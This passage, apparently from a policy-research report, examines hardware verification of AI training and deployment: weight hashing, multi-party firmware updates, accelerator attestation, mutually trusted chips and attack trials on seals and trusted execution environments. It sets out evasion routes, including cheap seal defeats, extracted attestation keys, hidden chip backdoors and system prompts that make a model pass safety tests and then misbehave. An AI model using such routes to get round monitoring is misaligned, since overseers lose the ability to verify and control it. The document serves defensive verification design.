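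The most doubtful part of the procedure is its assumption that the count at each accelerator is correct. The interlock could get this count by reading the performance counters, examining the kernels or estimating from power use, but these methods have the weaknesses listed earlier. If the count at every accelerator were 30% too low, the total would be too, however carefully the interlocks combined the figures.

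The method also misses work whose results the developer throws away. A developer might generate a thousand candidate solutions to a problem and keep only the best as training data. If a separate machine generated the other 999 and never sent anything, its operations would not appear in the log. The rule would have to state whether such work counts towards the limit.

### Matching the deployed model to the tested one

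Hashes can also show that a developer is using the model that evaluators tested. The idea predates the current proposals for AI chips. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) suggested hashing the software of military systems such as drones after an inspection, so that inspectors could later check whether anyone had changed it.

For a language model, the procedure could be:

1. Evaluators load the model into a protected device, which hashes the weights. After the tests, the device signs the hash together with the name of the test and the result.
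2. When the developer puts the model into service, another protected device hashes the weights it has loaded.
3. This device compares the two hashes and signs a certificate that they match, with its own identity and the time.

The verifier never sees the weights. A hash doesn't allow anyone to reconstruct them, and changing even one number produces a different hash.

This precision can also be inconvenient. Developers often compress a model before serving it by storing its weights with fewer digits, and the compressed version has a different hash even though it may behave almost identically. Evaluators could test the exact version that will go into service. Alternatively, a protected device could compress the model and sign a statement linking the old hash to the new one, though the earlier test results might not hold exactly for the compressed model.

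The device must also hash everything that acts as part of the model. Developers can change a model's behaviour with an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the base model and its adapter together at startup and uses that hash for all later work. The protected software then has to prevent anyone from changing the weights in memory, because the startup hash would not reveal such a change.

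Finding the weights may be hard if the prover does not cooperate. Baker and colleagues consider it an open problem to verify where a chip holds its model and data when the prover may be trying to disguise them.

#### What matching weights leave unproved

Two services can use identical weights and behave very differently. A developer may use the system prompt, the hidden instructions placed before each conversation, to tell the model to refuse dangerous requests during the tests and answer them afterwards. Evaluators may have tested the model as a plain chatbot before the developer gave it tools to run code or send money. The developer may also have removed filters that blocked harmful answers. The certificate would be correct in all of these cases.

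It also reveals little about later fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model has new weights, so it would fail the comparison on a protected device. But the developer could keep the certified model running for inspectors and serve the fine-tuned one from other machines. Ruling this out requires accounting for all the developer's chips.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes a second kind of signed statement, a certificate for each answer that ties the output to the model, the input and the system prompt. The verifier receives only hashes of the private parts. This is safe for weights but less so for short prompts, because the verifier could hash likely prompts and look for a match. Adding a secret random number to the prompt before hashing would prevent this.

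*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, found no vendor that offers such certificates and judged that they still need research and development. The closest features it found are signatures that Anthropic and Google attach to parts of a model's intermediate reasoning, but these signatures do not certify how the model produced the whole answer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) noted that existing hardware lacked the firmware to attest to the exact code and model a chip was running, and that this firmware might have to be unusually secure.

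Even a complete set of certificates would not cover what happens after the model's output leaves the machine. If that output is a command to another program, the verifier would need records from that program too.

### Updates that need several approvals

A guarantee processor will need new software when someone finds a flaw or the rules change. Whoever controls the updates could install firmware that signs false records, even with a genuine signing key and an intact enclosure.

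Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that an update should need approval from k of n parties. The device stores the public keys of all n parties and checks an update in these steps:

1. It computes a hash of the new firmware.
2. It ignores any signature from a party that is not on the list, and any second signature from the same party.
3. It checks the remaining signatures against the hash and counts the valid ones.
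4. It installs the update if there are at least k.

Suppose five states hold keys and any three can approve an update. If each state independently has a 5% chance of losing its key to a thief, the chance that a thief obtains at least three is about 0.12%, compared with 5% if there were only one key.

Raising k, the number of states that must sign an update, makes a malicious update harder to approve but an urgent repair easier to block. Blocking an update takes three refusals under a three-of-five rule but only one under a five-of-five rule. With five-of-five, a state that had secretly found a flaw could prevent its repair by withholding its signature.

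Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes. Adjusting a number within an agreed range might need a simple majority, while replacing the whole system might need a larger one. Updates that change the list of signers should have a high threshold, because otherwise three of the five states could remove the other two. The device must also refuse older firmware, because an outdated version with a known flaw would still have enough valid signatures.

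Voluntary updates are enough if the hardware only has to verify past use, because each attestation identifies the version that produced it and the verifier can reject records from outdated versions. Enforcing new rules requires more than voluntary updates, because an owner could decline to install them. The device could require a periodic licence that specifies the oldest acceptable version. With three-month licences, an owner could delay an update for up to three months.

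Some owners may want a guarantee that others will never take away certain uses. The designers could build in a minimum set of permissions that no update can revoke, but then nobody could fix a security flaw in that part without the owner's cooperation.

### What accelerators provided in 2026

Accelerators already on sale have some of these features. Nvidia's confidential computing turns an accelerator and part of its host computer into a trusted execution environment. The factory fuses a private signing key into each accelerator. At startup, the accelerator signs a report on its firmware and settings. A verification service checks this report and one from the CPU against a list of approved values. If both pass, the model's owner can release the key that decrypts the model's weights. The model then runs in a confidential virtual machine, a section of the computer whose contents the operator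 cannot read.

Support for several accelerators has improved with each generation:

| Generation | Largest protected group | Traffic between the accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | Eight, in certain air-cooled servers | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | Eight | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | A rack of 72 | Protected across the rack, according to Nvidia |

The Hopper and Blackwell details come from Nertney and Mandakolathur. Nvidia describes the Vera Rubin version as the first trusted execution environment to cover a whole rack. A training run on 100,000 accelerators would still take about 1,400 such racks, and the verifier would need a trustworthy way to combine their reports.

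Protection against physical attack is much weaker. The white paper promises to resist "basic" physical attacks, such as a device that someone inserts into a cable or memory connection to read the data passing through it. It excludes "sophisticated" ones. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of a deployment guide last updated in June 2026, is more cautious and lists physical attack and side channels among the threats that the system does not protect against. (A side channel is an unintended leak, for example through power use or timing.)

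The factory key does not depend on any enclosure, so opening the server does not erase it. An accelerator could therefore keep producing valid attestations after someone opened its case and tampered with the wiring. According to Nvidia, attestation usually happens only once, at startup, whereas a verifier would want regular signed reports while the machine is working.

The design is hard for outsiders to check. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together how the system works from scattered sources, because the only open-source component was the driver module through which an operating system controls the accelerator. For some parts, the paper could offer only informed guesses.

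Other designs have similar gaps. *SoK*, a 2026 review by Wang, Huang and colleagues of 51 trusted execution environments for accelerators, found that many do not encrypt memory and so cannot defend against physical threats. Most also lack features needed to ensure correct attestation, and only 12 have published source code. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes connecting an accelerator without such features to a protected CPU, though security then depends heavily on that connection.

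Existing trusted execution environments could be useful before anyone builds a full flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne describe two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are using these environments to produce signed records of how a model was trained. A regulator could put such machines in tamper-evident cases, which would supply some of the missing physical evidence. Breaking the case would not destroy the signing key, so the regulator would learn of a break-in only at the next inspection. It would then have to distrust every record signed since the previous inspection.

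## Making hardware that rival parties can both trust

A seal also protects any backdoor already inside a monitoring device, so two rival states both need to be satisfied with the device before they seal it. The verifier fears that the device was built to report falsely, for example by no longer counting operations once it receives a secret signal. The prover fears that it was built for spying or sabotage. A monitor that can read an accelerator's memory could leak a model's weights, and one that sits on the accelerator's only data path could shut the accelerator down in a crisis. Baker and colleagues recommend keeping such devices off the internet, partly so that the verifier cannot easily send a command to many of them at once.

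If one side makes the device, the other has to examine it and could tamper with it in the process. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), a paper on nuclear arms control, points out that the inspected country may get intrusive access to the inspectors' equipment while checking it, perhaps with no inspector present, which would be an excellent opportunity to alter it.

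### What warhead inspectors built

Nuclear inspectors have long needed hardware that rival parties can both trust. An inspector may want to confirm that an object contains weapons-grade plutonium, but the measurement can also reveal secrets of a warhead's design. An information barrier is a device that takes the sensitive measurement, compares it with an agreed criterion and shows only whether the object passed.

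The United Kingdom and Norway began building a device for checking plutonium together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so Britain could not share any weapons information with it. According to the UK government, the team started with cobalt-60 as a stand-in for plutonium so that both sides could discuss the design freely. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes the resulting device, a battery-powered unit made from standard commercial components that checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeds a threshold.

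In 2012 the team tested the unit at Dounreay in Scotland on plutonium samples of a few hundred grams. They then improved its accuracy and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. The barrier could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the two governments were still working out how to interpret a pass from an unknown object in a working facility. In a 2010 exercise, Norwegian inspectors had learned so little about the building and the containers that they could not rule out a faked measurement.

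*Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) objects that an information barrier moves the problem from the warhead to the barrier's own software and electronics, which might contain spyware or backdoors. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) responds to this problem by removing all digital electronics from the measurement.

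Their device fires pulses of neutrons at an object. Slower neutrons arrive later, so the arrival time shows a neutron's energy, and each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive within an agreed window:

1. After each pulse, a capacitor charges at a steady rate, so its voltage shows how much time has passed.
2. One circuit opens a gate when the voltage reaches an agreed level, and another closes it at a higher level.
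3. While the gate is shut, a transistor diverts the detector's signal to ground, so nothing records it.
4. A row of lights shows how many neutrons arrived while the gate was open.

The device distinguished highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a genuine warhead part, from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. The inspector would see only the counts from two windows. Even those counts might reveal something about the part, so a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness sits in the beam to disguise them.

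The circuit has about 500 parts, all large enough to X-ray or test one by one, and only 15 carry the raw signal. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still swap a part at the factory or in transit. They have not yet worked out a certification procedure or a way to check the detector, power supply and cables.

A monitor for AI hardware cannot be this simple, because it needs digital chips to hash a fast data stream and sign a log. The remaining options are to make those chips easier to check or to avoid relying on any one of them.

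### Publishing the design and scanning the chips

Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the full design of the guarantee processor. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest that engineers from rival states could develop verification technology together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear weapons. Alternatively, states could develop the technology in public and pay outsiders to find flaws.

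A published design does not show what the factory actually made. Baker and colleagues describe how a laboratory could check:

1. Choose chips at random from those delivered.
2. Remove each chip's layers one at a time and scan them with an electron microscope.
3. Compare the images with the published layout.
4. Reconstruct the circuit from the layout and confirm that it matches the published design, with nothing added.
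5. Search the design itself for backdoors, using tests and, where possible, mathematical proof.

The last step matters most when the designer is also under suspicion. For the fourth step, the laboratory could instead rerun the software that turned the design into a layout. But that software may produce a different layout each time, and designing a modern chip can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

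Scanning is slow because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding this up by stripping separate copies of the chip down to different layers, scanning several chips at once and using many electron beams on each layer. This would cost more. A laboratory could also scan only the part of the chip that handles security, provided it confirms that that part is not a decoy and that the rest of the chip depends on it.

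Scanning destroys the chip, so the laboratory can examine only a sample. Suppose it scans 300 chips out of 10,000. If 100 of the 10,000 contain a backdoor, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one chip does, the chance is 3%. Harack and colleagues note that sampling does not protect against attacks that need only one altered chip, such as one that gives a spy access to unencrypted data from a whole group of accelerators.

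Leading chips are even harder to check. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody knows how to image a leading chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying it, or how to prove that two such chips are identical. Rival states could instead watch each other's chips being made, but manufacturers would probably resist because this could expose their trade secrets.

Some backdoors may not show up in a scan. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* cites researchers who built one by changing only the dopants, the impurities that determine how each part of the silicon conducts. Because they added no components and left the layout unchanged, the backdoor was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues cite research suggesting that scanning a small area closely may reveal another subtle kind of backdoor, which uses analogue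 circuitry.

Factory staff offer some further protection. A manufacturing expert told Baker and colleagues that a change to an existing chip design needs several approvals, so many people at the chip maker would normally know about it. This helps against a few corrupt employees, but less against a state that controls the whole factory.

### Configuring the chip after manufacture

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip made of many similar logic blocks, which its user connects into a circuit after buying it. Petrie and Aarne give three reasons to use one for some or all of the checking. Outsiders can audit the published configuration, the regular structure may make physical alterations easier to spot, and the user can choose among many configurations that do the same job. Because of that choice, the manufacturer would not know which blocks will later hold the signing key or the operation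 counter, so a backdoor aimed at either would probably fail.

The circuitry that loads the configuration is still fixed at the factory, so somebody has to check it. The chip also depends on the parts around it. The low-trust working paper notes that a network tap needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn light into bits, and that securing their supply takes years, even when only one country has to trust the processors.

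### Requiring several processors to agree

Petrie and Aarne also suggest buying guarantee processors from different makers and running the same instructions on all of them. With three processors, the device would follow whichever answer at least two gave, so an attacker would have to corrupt two processors in compatible ways to falsify a record. Makers of safety-critical systems use a similar method to catch faults.

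Majority voting does little to prevent spying, because all three processors have access to the confidential data and any of them might leak it. Petrie and Aarne also warn that more processors may increase the chance that a compromised one could sabotage the accelerator. If the prover made one processor and influenced the maker of another, those two could outvote the verifier's processor.

The working paper avoids this by requiring unanimity. It describes an isolated facility where at least three computers would examine samples of the prover's data. Each computer would come from a different supply chain, and the prover, the verifier and a third party would each trust one of them. All the computers receive the same data, and no result leaves the facility unless their outputs match. The verifier therefore has to trust only its own computer, which can block a false result. The prover uses its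 own computer to confirm that the outgoing message contains only the agreed result.

Under this rule, any one computer can stop the process, and a stoppage can leak information. The verifier's computer could be programmed to disagree whenever it detected a particular feature in the prover's model, which would leak one bit each time. The working paper therefore recommends that the parties agree on a limit for such faults and investigate if the limit is exceeded. It does not resolve how to protect the alarm that reports a disagreement.

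Requiring all the computers to agree also gives no protection if they all contain the same flaw, so they should share as few components and as little code as possible. That is difficult for fast AI chips, which very few companies make. The working paper proposes having a small trusted computer direct an untrusted fast chip. The small computer sends the chip the inputs of a calculation but not the answer that the prover claimed, so a rigged chip cannot simply repeat that answer. The small computer then compares the chip's answer with the claimed one.

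### Using parts simple enough to inspect

Both sides still have to trust the parts that control where data can go. The working paper proposes using optical components that contain no logic for these parts. A basic splitter, for example, is two glass fibres fused together so that light from one enters both. A one-way link can have only a laser at one end and only a light detector at the other, so the receiving end has nothing that could send a signal back. The prover can also attach splitters to check for light travelling the wrong way.

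A verifier's device might still hide information in the exact colour or timing of its light. To remove that information, the prover's equipment would convert the light into an electrical signal and resend the message with a new laser and its own timing. A splitter would return a copy of the new light to the verifier's device, which could check that the prover had not changed the message.

The working paper suggests making these parts easy to replace if checking them properly means destroying them, so that either side can take one to a laboratory at short notice. These parts are probably the easiest for rivals to trust, but they can only route and copy data. Counting operations and signing records require a processor.

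### Protecting the device from factory to installation

A laboratory's findings about a device apply only until somebody has a chance to alter or replace it. Petrie and Aarne note that monitors added to existing accelerators may need extra supply-chain security. Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator chip makes it hard for a smuggler to divert accelerators before the processor is installed.

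During the handover, one side could deliver more devices than the agreement needs, and the other could randomly choose some to dismantle and leave the rest for installation. The supplier must not be able to predict the choice or swap the remaining devices afterwards. The UK government (2012) reports that in the 2010 exercise, the host insisted on supplying and operating the equipment but accepted random selection and confirmatory inspection.

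Tamper-evident enclosures are useful at this stage, provided both sides watch the selection and close the enclosures together. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that equipment needs protection during deployment, operation and retrieval. Protection during retrieval matters to the prover because a device returned to the verifier's laboratory could have secrets in its memory.

A chip's designer usually holds the keys that authorise its firmware, and Baker and colleagues recommend revoking those keys if either side distrusts the designer. Malicious firmware might also falsify its own attestation, so laboratories may need to scan the memory that holds the first code the chip runs.

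### Whether rivals could trust the same processor

Petrie and Aarne think both sides could come to trust a small, open guarantee processor. The working paper treats any information-processing chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the party relying on it made it domestically. It recommends that researchers give much lower priority to processors that rival states could both trust.

Its main evidence is that nuclear researchers tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Kowitt and colleagues are similarly pessimistic, saying that current inspection methods cannot rule out hidden logic among millions of transistors with features of about 50 nanometres. Leading chip makers moved to smaller features more than a decade ago. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about older chips, and cite images of Intel's Pentium from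 the 1990s.

The answer probably depends on how much the processor has to do.

| Circuit | Approximate size | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|
| Kowitt and colleagues' barrier | 500 parts | Every part |
| Original Pentium | 3 million transistors | The layout, under a microscope |
| 1/192 of a leading accelerator | Hundreds of millions of transistors | A random sample, by destructive scanning |
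| A leading accelerator | Tens of billions of transistors | A few samples, at great expense |

Petrie and Aarne would ideally like a guarantee processor with about 1/192 of an accelerator's computing power, but it could well be too complex to inspect thoroughly. A processor that only counted, hashed and signed could be far smaller, and it could direct a separate, untrusted chip to repeat the calculations.

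The two sides also need different levels of assurance. Random scans may be enough for a verifier enforcing a limit on large training runs, since cheating on that scale takes many altered chips, but not for a prover worried about a single leak. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover physically restrict the amount and content of what a monitoring device can send. Even a chip built to spy would then have few ways to send secrets out, so the prover would not need proof that the chip is harmless. The restriction would not prevent sabotage, which is a good reason to prefer monitors that only copy data over ones that can block it.

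## Testing whether the protection holds

Measurements can show how small a hole an enclosure should detect, but only attack trials can show whether a determined person can get past it and the people who inspect it. Independent teams have attacked seals, cryptographic processors and TEEs for decades and have usually succeeded, often with cheap equipment.

### Tamper-indicating seals

Most of the evidence on seals comes from Roger Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The team counted a seal as defeated if someone could open it and reseal the container, using the original seal or a counterfeit, without being detected. Cutting a seal off did not count, because an inspector would notice.

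*Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reported 289 attacks on 198 seals, and every seal failed. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reported that the team had by then developed 393 attacks on 244 designs and defeated every design, including seals used in nuclear applications. The table shows results for the fastest attack on each design.

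| Measure | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The attack times are for one well-practised person using low-tech methods, and they exclude the time spent practising. Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones. Each extra dollar in price added an average of 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat a seal, and price accounted for only about 1% of the variation in that time (correlation 0.10).

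Inspectors rarely had a chance to catch the attacks, so "all 244 defeated" is a weaker result than it sounds. The team ran rigorous blind tests with the seal's actual users or inspectors for 7% of the attacks and less formal tests for another 7%, about 55 attacks in all. For 52%, the users accepted that the attack would work after a demonstration or a briefing. For the remaining 34%, the team relied on its own judgement.

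Blind tests can also make inspectors look better than they are. Johnston and Garcia remark in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* that managers often send their best inspectors, who know they are being tested and look harder than usual. The two biases work in opposite directions, so the success rate of these attacks in ordinary use is uncertain, though it is probably still high given how quickly the team found most of the attacks.

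Johnston and Garcia sorted the 289 attacks by how thorough an inspection each could survive, from a routine check to the best forensic examination. They put about 15% in the top category because they could think of no technology that would reveal them. This implies that more careful inspection in a good laboratory could have detected most of the others.

According to Johnston, 60% of the attacks had simple and inexpensive countermeasures. These more often changed how people installed and inspected the seal than the seal itself. Another 27% had feasible countermeasures that were harder or more expensive. But the 2002 study found that users almost never adopted the simple changes. Johnston and Garcia describe security managers who relaxed when they heard that a remedy existed and then never applied it.

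Johnston thinks the basic flaw of conventional seals is that they must preserve the sign of tampering until someone inspects them, which gives an attacker time to hide it. Johnston's team therefore built nearly two dozen prototypes of "anti-evidence" seals, which store a piece of information when closed and erase it when opened, so the attacker has nothing to hide. *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) describes one with parts costing under $8. Enclosures that lose their signing key when damaged work on the same principle, so the seal results are least discouraging for them. However, the favourable assessment of anti-evidence seals comes from the team that invented them.

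### An IBM cryptographic processor

The IBM 4758 was a cryptographic processor that banks used to protect the keys behind cash machines, and its hardware had the highest FIPS 140 certification. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted keys from one running IBM's standard banking software. They needed about 20 minutes of access to the device, the permissions of one authorised employee, a $995 circuit board and about two days of computing. IBM released corrected software a few months later.

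Bond and Clayton exploited a flaw in the banking software, which the hardware certificate did not cover. They did not break the enclosure, and an inspector would have found the device in perfect condition, so the result is poor evidence that people can open such enclosures unnoticed. It does suggest that a test confined to the enclosure can miss the easiest way to the key. Anyone testing a guarantee processor should therefore let the attackers try its software and commands as well as its enclosure.

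### The 2025 attacks on trusted execution environments

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on the TEEs in Intel and AMD server processors. Teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and TEE.fail, and teams at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, which uses a home-made module. The figures for WireTap come from SecurityWeek, and those for TEE.fail come from the team's own summary, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

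| Attack | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel server's attestation key within 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM | Under 50 euros | Reached protected data on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys from newer Intel servers and other secret keys from AMD's |

Earlier work had estimated that the equipment for this kind of attack cost around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts and think hobbyists could do the same. The Intel machines they attacked had the newest security updates and a fully trusted status. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, which the owner of a data centre already does.

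With a stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues also defeated attestation for Nvidia's accelerators. They ran AI workloads without any TEE protection while still passing Nvidia's attestation check, and they could present another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own. The attestation of the whole machine depended on a processor beside the accelerator, so they did not need to break into the accelerator itself. A verifier relying on such reports could have received valid signatures for work done elsewhere.

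The attacks show that a TEE cannot replace a tamper-evident enclosure. All three require someone to get inside the server, which a good enclosure should record, but none of the servers had one, so the attacks did not test this. Without an enclosure, an inspector who arrives afterwards may find nothing, since KU Leuven reports that Battering RAM can leave no trace. KU Leuven lists data-centre maintenance staff among the people who could carry out that attack.

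#### How the vendors replied

Intel and AMD replied that these attacks were outside what they promise their products will resist. Intel declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws, and it maintained that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Intel did point to an optional mode on its newer processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations for TEE.fail.

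These replies are consistent with what the companies had promised. But as Chuang and colleagues point out, many customers use TEEs so that they don't have to trust whoever operates the machine. A treaty verifier would use them for the same reason.

Intel has since set out the limits of its protection more clearly. In a technical paper, Intel (2026) rates even the stronger mode as giving only partial protection against physical attacks that read or alter data in memory, and none against those that replace the data with an older copy. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that no update can repair the memory encryption in its current processors.

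AMD has shown that a vendor can sometimes fix a physical weakness that it regards as out of scope. According to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD released updates in December 2025 against a different attack that also needed physical access.

The next generation of hardware may do better. AMD lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" among the features of its EPYC 9006 processors, known as Venice, but does not name any particular attack in that entry. xpu.pub (2026) expected the first models to ship in the last quarter of 2026. StorageReview reports that Venice has a FIPS 140-3 certificate at level 1, which does not require a module to show signs of tampering. Someone needs to repeat the 2025 attacks on the new processors before a verifier treats the vulnerabilities as fixed.

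#### Proving where a machine is

Most of the remedies available in 2026 try to keep attackers away from the machine. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers waiting for robust hardware fixes unrealistic and proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for each processor it houses. A customer checks the processor's identity number against the certificate, which adds about five milliseconds to the verification. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) describe a similar Intel scheme in a draft standard, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*.

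Such certificates help a customer who trusts the cloud company. In treaty verification, the organisation that houses the machine is the suspect, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. The verifier could instead have its inspectors, rather than the owner, sign the certificate when they seal an enclosure. The certificate would then tie an attestation to a machine the inspectors had examined, and attestations from an unregistered machine would fail the check.

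A machine's certificate would still be only as reliable as its seal. A key stolen from a registered machine would match that machine's certificate, and the certificate could stay valid after the evidence for it was out of date. Intel's generator makes endorsements valid for five years by default, although Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. Inspectors would do better to set each certificate to expire when the next inspection is due.

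### One device or thousands

Any of these successes disproves a claim that a protection is perfect. But a limit on large training runs can work without perfect protection, because a cheat would have to open many devices and inspectors need only a good chance of finding one of them.

Suppose a site has 10,000 sealed accelerators, and the owner secretly opens 1,300, the number in Shavit's example of a forbidden run. Inspectors examine 300 at random, and about 39 of those will have been opened. If they recognise a tampered unit only 10% of the time, they still have a 98% chance of finding at least one. If they recognise one only 1% of the time, the chance falls to 32%. If the attack leaves no sign at all, the chance is zero, however many units they examine.

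At the median time and cost per seal, one practised person could defeat 10,000 seals in about 120 hours with $900 of materials. That is too little work to protect a data centre that relied on ordinary seals. The data centre would have to depend on the chance that an inspector notices each opened seal, which Johnston's team measured rigorously for only a small share of its attacks.

Chuang and colleagues could also use a single extracted key to sign false reports for any processor. If a verifier accepted every genuine Intel key, an owner who dismantled one server might be able to deceive it about a whole data centre. Registering a separate key for each device would prevent this, because the owner would then have to extract a key from every device whose records it wanted to falsify.

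A thief after model weights still needs only one success, however many units the inspectors examine.

### Designing an acceptance test

Johnston argues that a seal can no more "pass" a vulnerability assessment than a person can pass an IQ test, and that an assessment that finds no weaknesses is worthless and should be redone. The purpose is to find weaknesses while the designer can still correct them.

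Governments eventually have to decide whether to rely on a particular enclosure, so they need a test result they can compare with a requirement. An acceptance test could provide one if it applied only to a stated design, attacker and inspection procedure. It should follow several rounds of open-ended assessment earlier in development.

A sound test might have these stages:

1. **State the attacker.** The organisers specify who is attacking, what they want, how much they may spend and how long they have. An example would be eight specialists with $2 million and six months, trying to copy a signing key unnoticed.
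2. **Let the attackers prepare.** They receive the full design and enough units to practise on and destroy. They may attack the software, the inspection equipment and the records as well as the enclosure.
3. **Age the units.** The organisers expose every unit to the heat, vibration and shipping it would meet in several years of use.
4. **Carry out repairs.** Technicians open some units, replace parts and reseal them under the normal procedure. In some of these visits, an attacker takes the place of a technician.
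5. **Inspect blind.** Ordinary inspectors examine a mixture of tampered and untouched units in random order, with the time and tools they would have in the field. They do not know how many are tampered.
6. **Publish the results.** The organisers report the share of tampered units that the inspectors missed and the share of untouched units that they wrongly rejected, together with the attackers' costs.

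A test is more realistic if the attackers know the design, since a state would probably obtain it anyway. The attackers also need enough units to work on. Johnston and Garcia say that effective assessments need dozens of samples, if not hundreds, but that sponsors often gave them only one and wanted it back undamaged.

The third stage is partly an ordinary durability test, which Johnston warns against confusing with a vulnerability assessment. A seal can survive years of vibration and still be easy to defeat. The test should still include ageing, because worn but untouched units cause false alarms and wear may hide real tampering. For AI hardware, the ageing should include repeated heating and cooling, as happens when training jobs start and stop.

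Repairs should have their own stage because they give an attacker a legitimate reason to be inside. The WireTap attack took 45 minutes to extract a key, and a difficult repair could easily take longer.

#### How many units to test

A small trial cannot show that inspectors' miss rate is very low. If inspectors catch all n tampered units in independent trials, the organisers can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below roughly 3/n. Catching all of 60 tampered units would support a miss rate below 5%, and catching all of 300 would support one below 1%.

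At a false-alarm rate of 1%, inspecting 10,000 untouched enclosures would produce about 100 false accusations. By the same rule, showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 inspections of untouched enclosures without a false alarm. Several inspectors could examine each enclosure, although repeated inspections of one enclosure provide less evidence than inspections of different ones.

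At $30,000 each, 300 accelerators would cost $9 million. Most trials could use dummy units, with a heater of the same power replacing the chip, as long as the attackers do not need a working accelerator. Testing a smaller number of real machines could then show whether the dummies were a fair substitute.

The organisers should report the miss rate separately for each method of attack. If inspectors always catch nine methods and never catch the tenth, the average miss rate across methods is 10%, but an attacker who has rehearsed all ten will use the tenth. The radio trials on a server may have this problem. If the cheaper radio chips always miss a needle at the same positions, an attacker who knows those positions could succeed nearly every time.

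The organisers could also ask the attackers to alter fifty units in a row, to test whether cheating could spread to many devices. If the time per unit falls quickly and the inspectors find nothing, the attack has become routine. If the attackers damage one unit in ten, they could hardly repeat the attack across a data centre unnoticed.

#### Who should run it

Johnston and Garcia found that manufacturers and vendors often test their own products and report few problems. They want assessors to disclose their identity, qualifications and any conflict of interest in every assessment. They also want assessors to record how many attacks they devised, how far they developed each one, what inside information they used, and how much time and money each attack took. A public summary should leave out details that would help an attacker.

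A treaty complicates the choice of testers. The verifier's experts have strong reason to look for missed tampering. The prover's experts have good reason to look for false alarms, but if they find a way past the protection, their government may prefer to keep it secret. Each side should therefore run its own attack team, and a third, independent team would be a useful check on both.

Cost and embarrassment also limit testing. Johnston's team uses a twelve-step process that begins with learning how people really use a seal and ends with perfecting, demonstrating and rigorously testing the attacks and countermeasures. Sponsors rarely paid for the last four steps, which were expensive, hard to make realistic, and uncomfortable for security managers because they proved that the weaknesses were real.

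Even if the protection survives, a test with a $2 million budget is weak evidence that it would hold against a state that can spend a thousand times as much, and nobody can know whether the attackers found the best method. A good result also becomes out of date as equipment gets cheaper. The cost of equipment for attacks on TEEs, for example, fell from $170,000 to under $1,000. The organisers should repeat the test at regular intervals and after any change to the design or the inspection procedure.

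### Whether any AI enclosure has passed

As of December 2026, no enclosure for AI accelerators is known to have passed a test of this kind. The early flexHEG prototype was not intended to meet the full security requirements, and TamperSec's enclosures were still in development when the company advertised for staff.

The closest published experiments are the radio trials on a server and a desktop computer. The server trial is the closer of the two, but its designers ran it themselves, without independent attackers, human inspectors or repair visits. Commercial modules with the highest FIPS 140 rating have had more independent scrutiny, but they are much smaller and run much cooler than an accelerator.

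Any figure for how often inspectors would miss tampering with an AI enclosure is therefore still an assumption. A first trial with sixty tampered dummy trays and sixty untouched ones could measure this rate without a chip maker's cooperation.

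## Inspecting, repairing and judging alarms

An attack trial can measure how often inspectors recognise a tampered enclosure. Once the hardware is in use, inspectors also have to reach a tampered enclosure while the damage is still visible, then distinguish it from the many that have broken down or that technicians have opened for repairs.

### Why someone has to look

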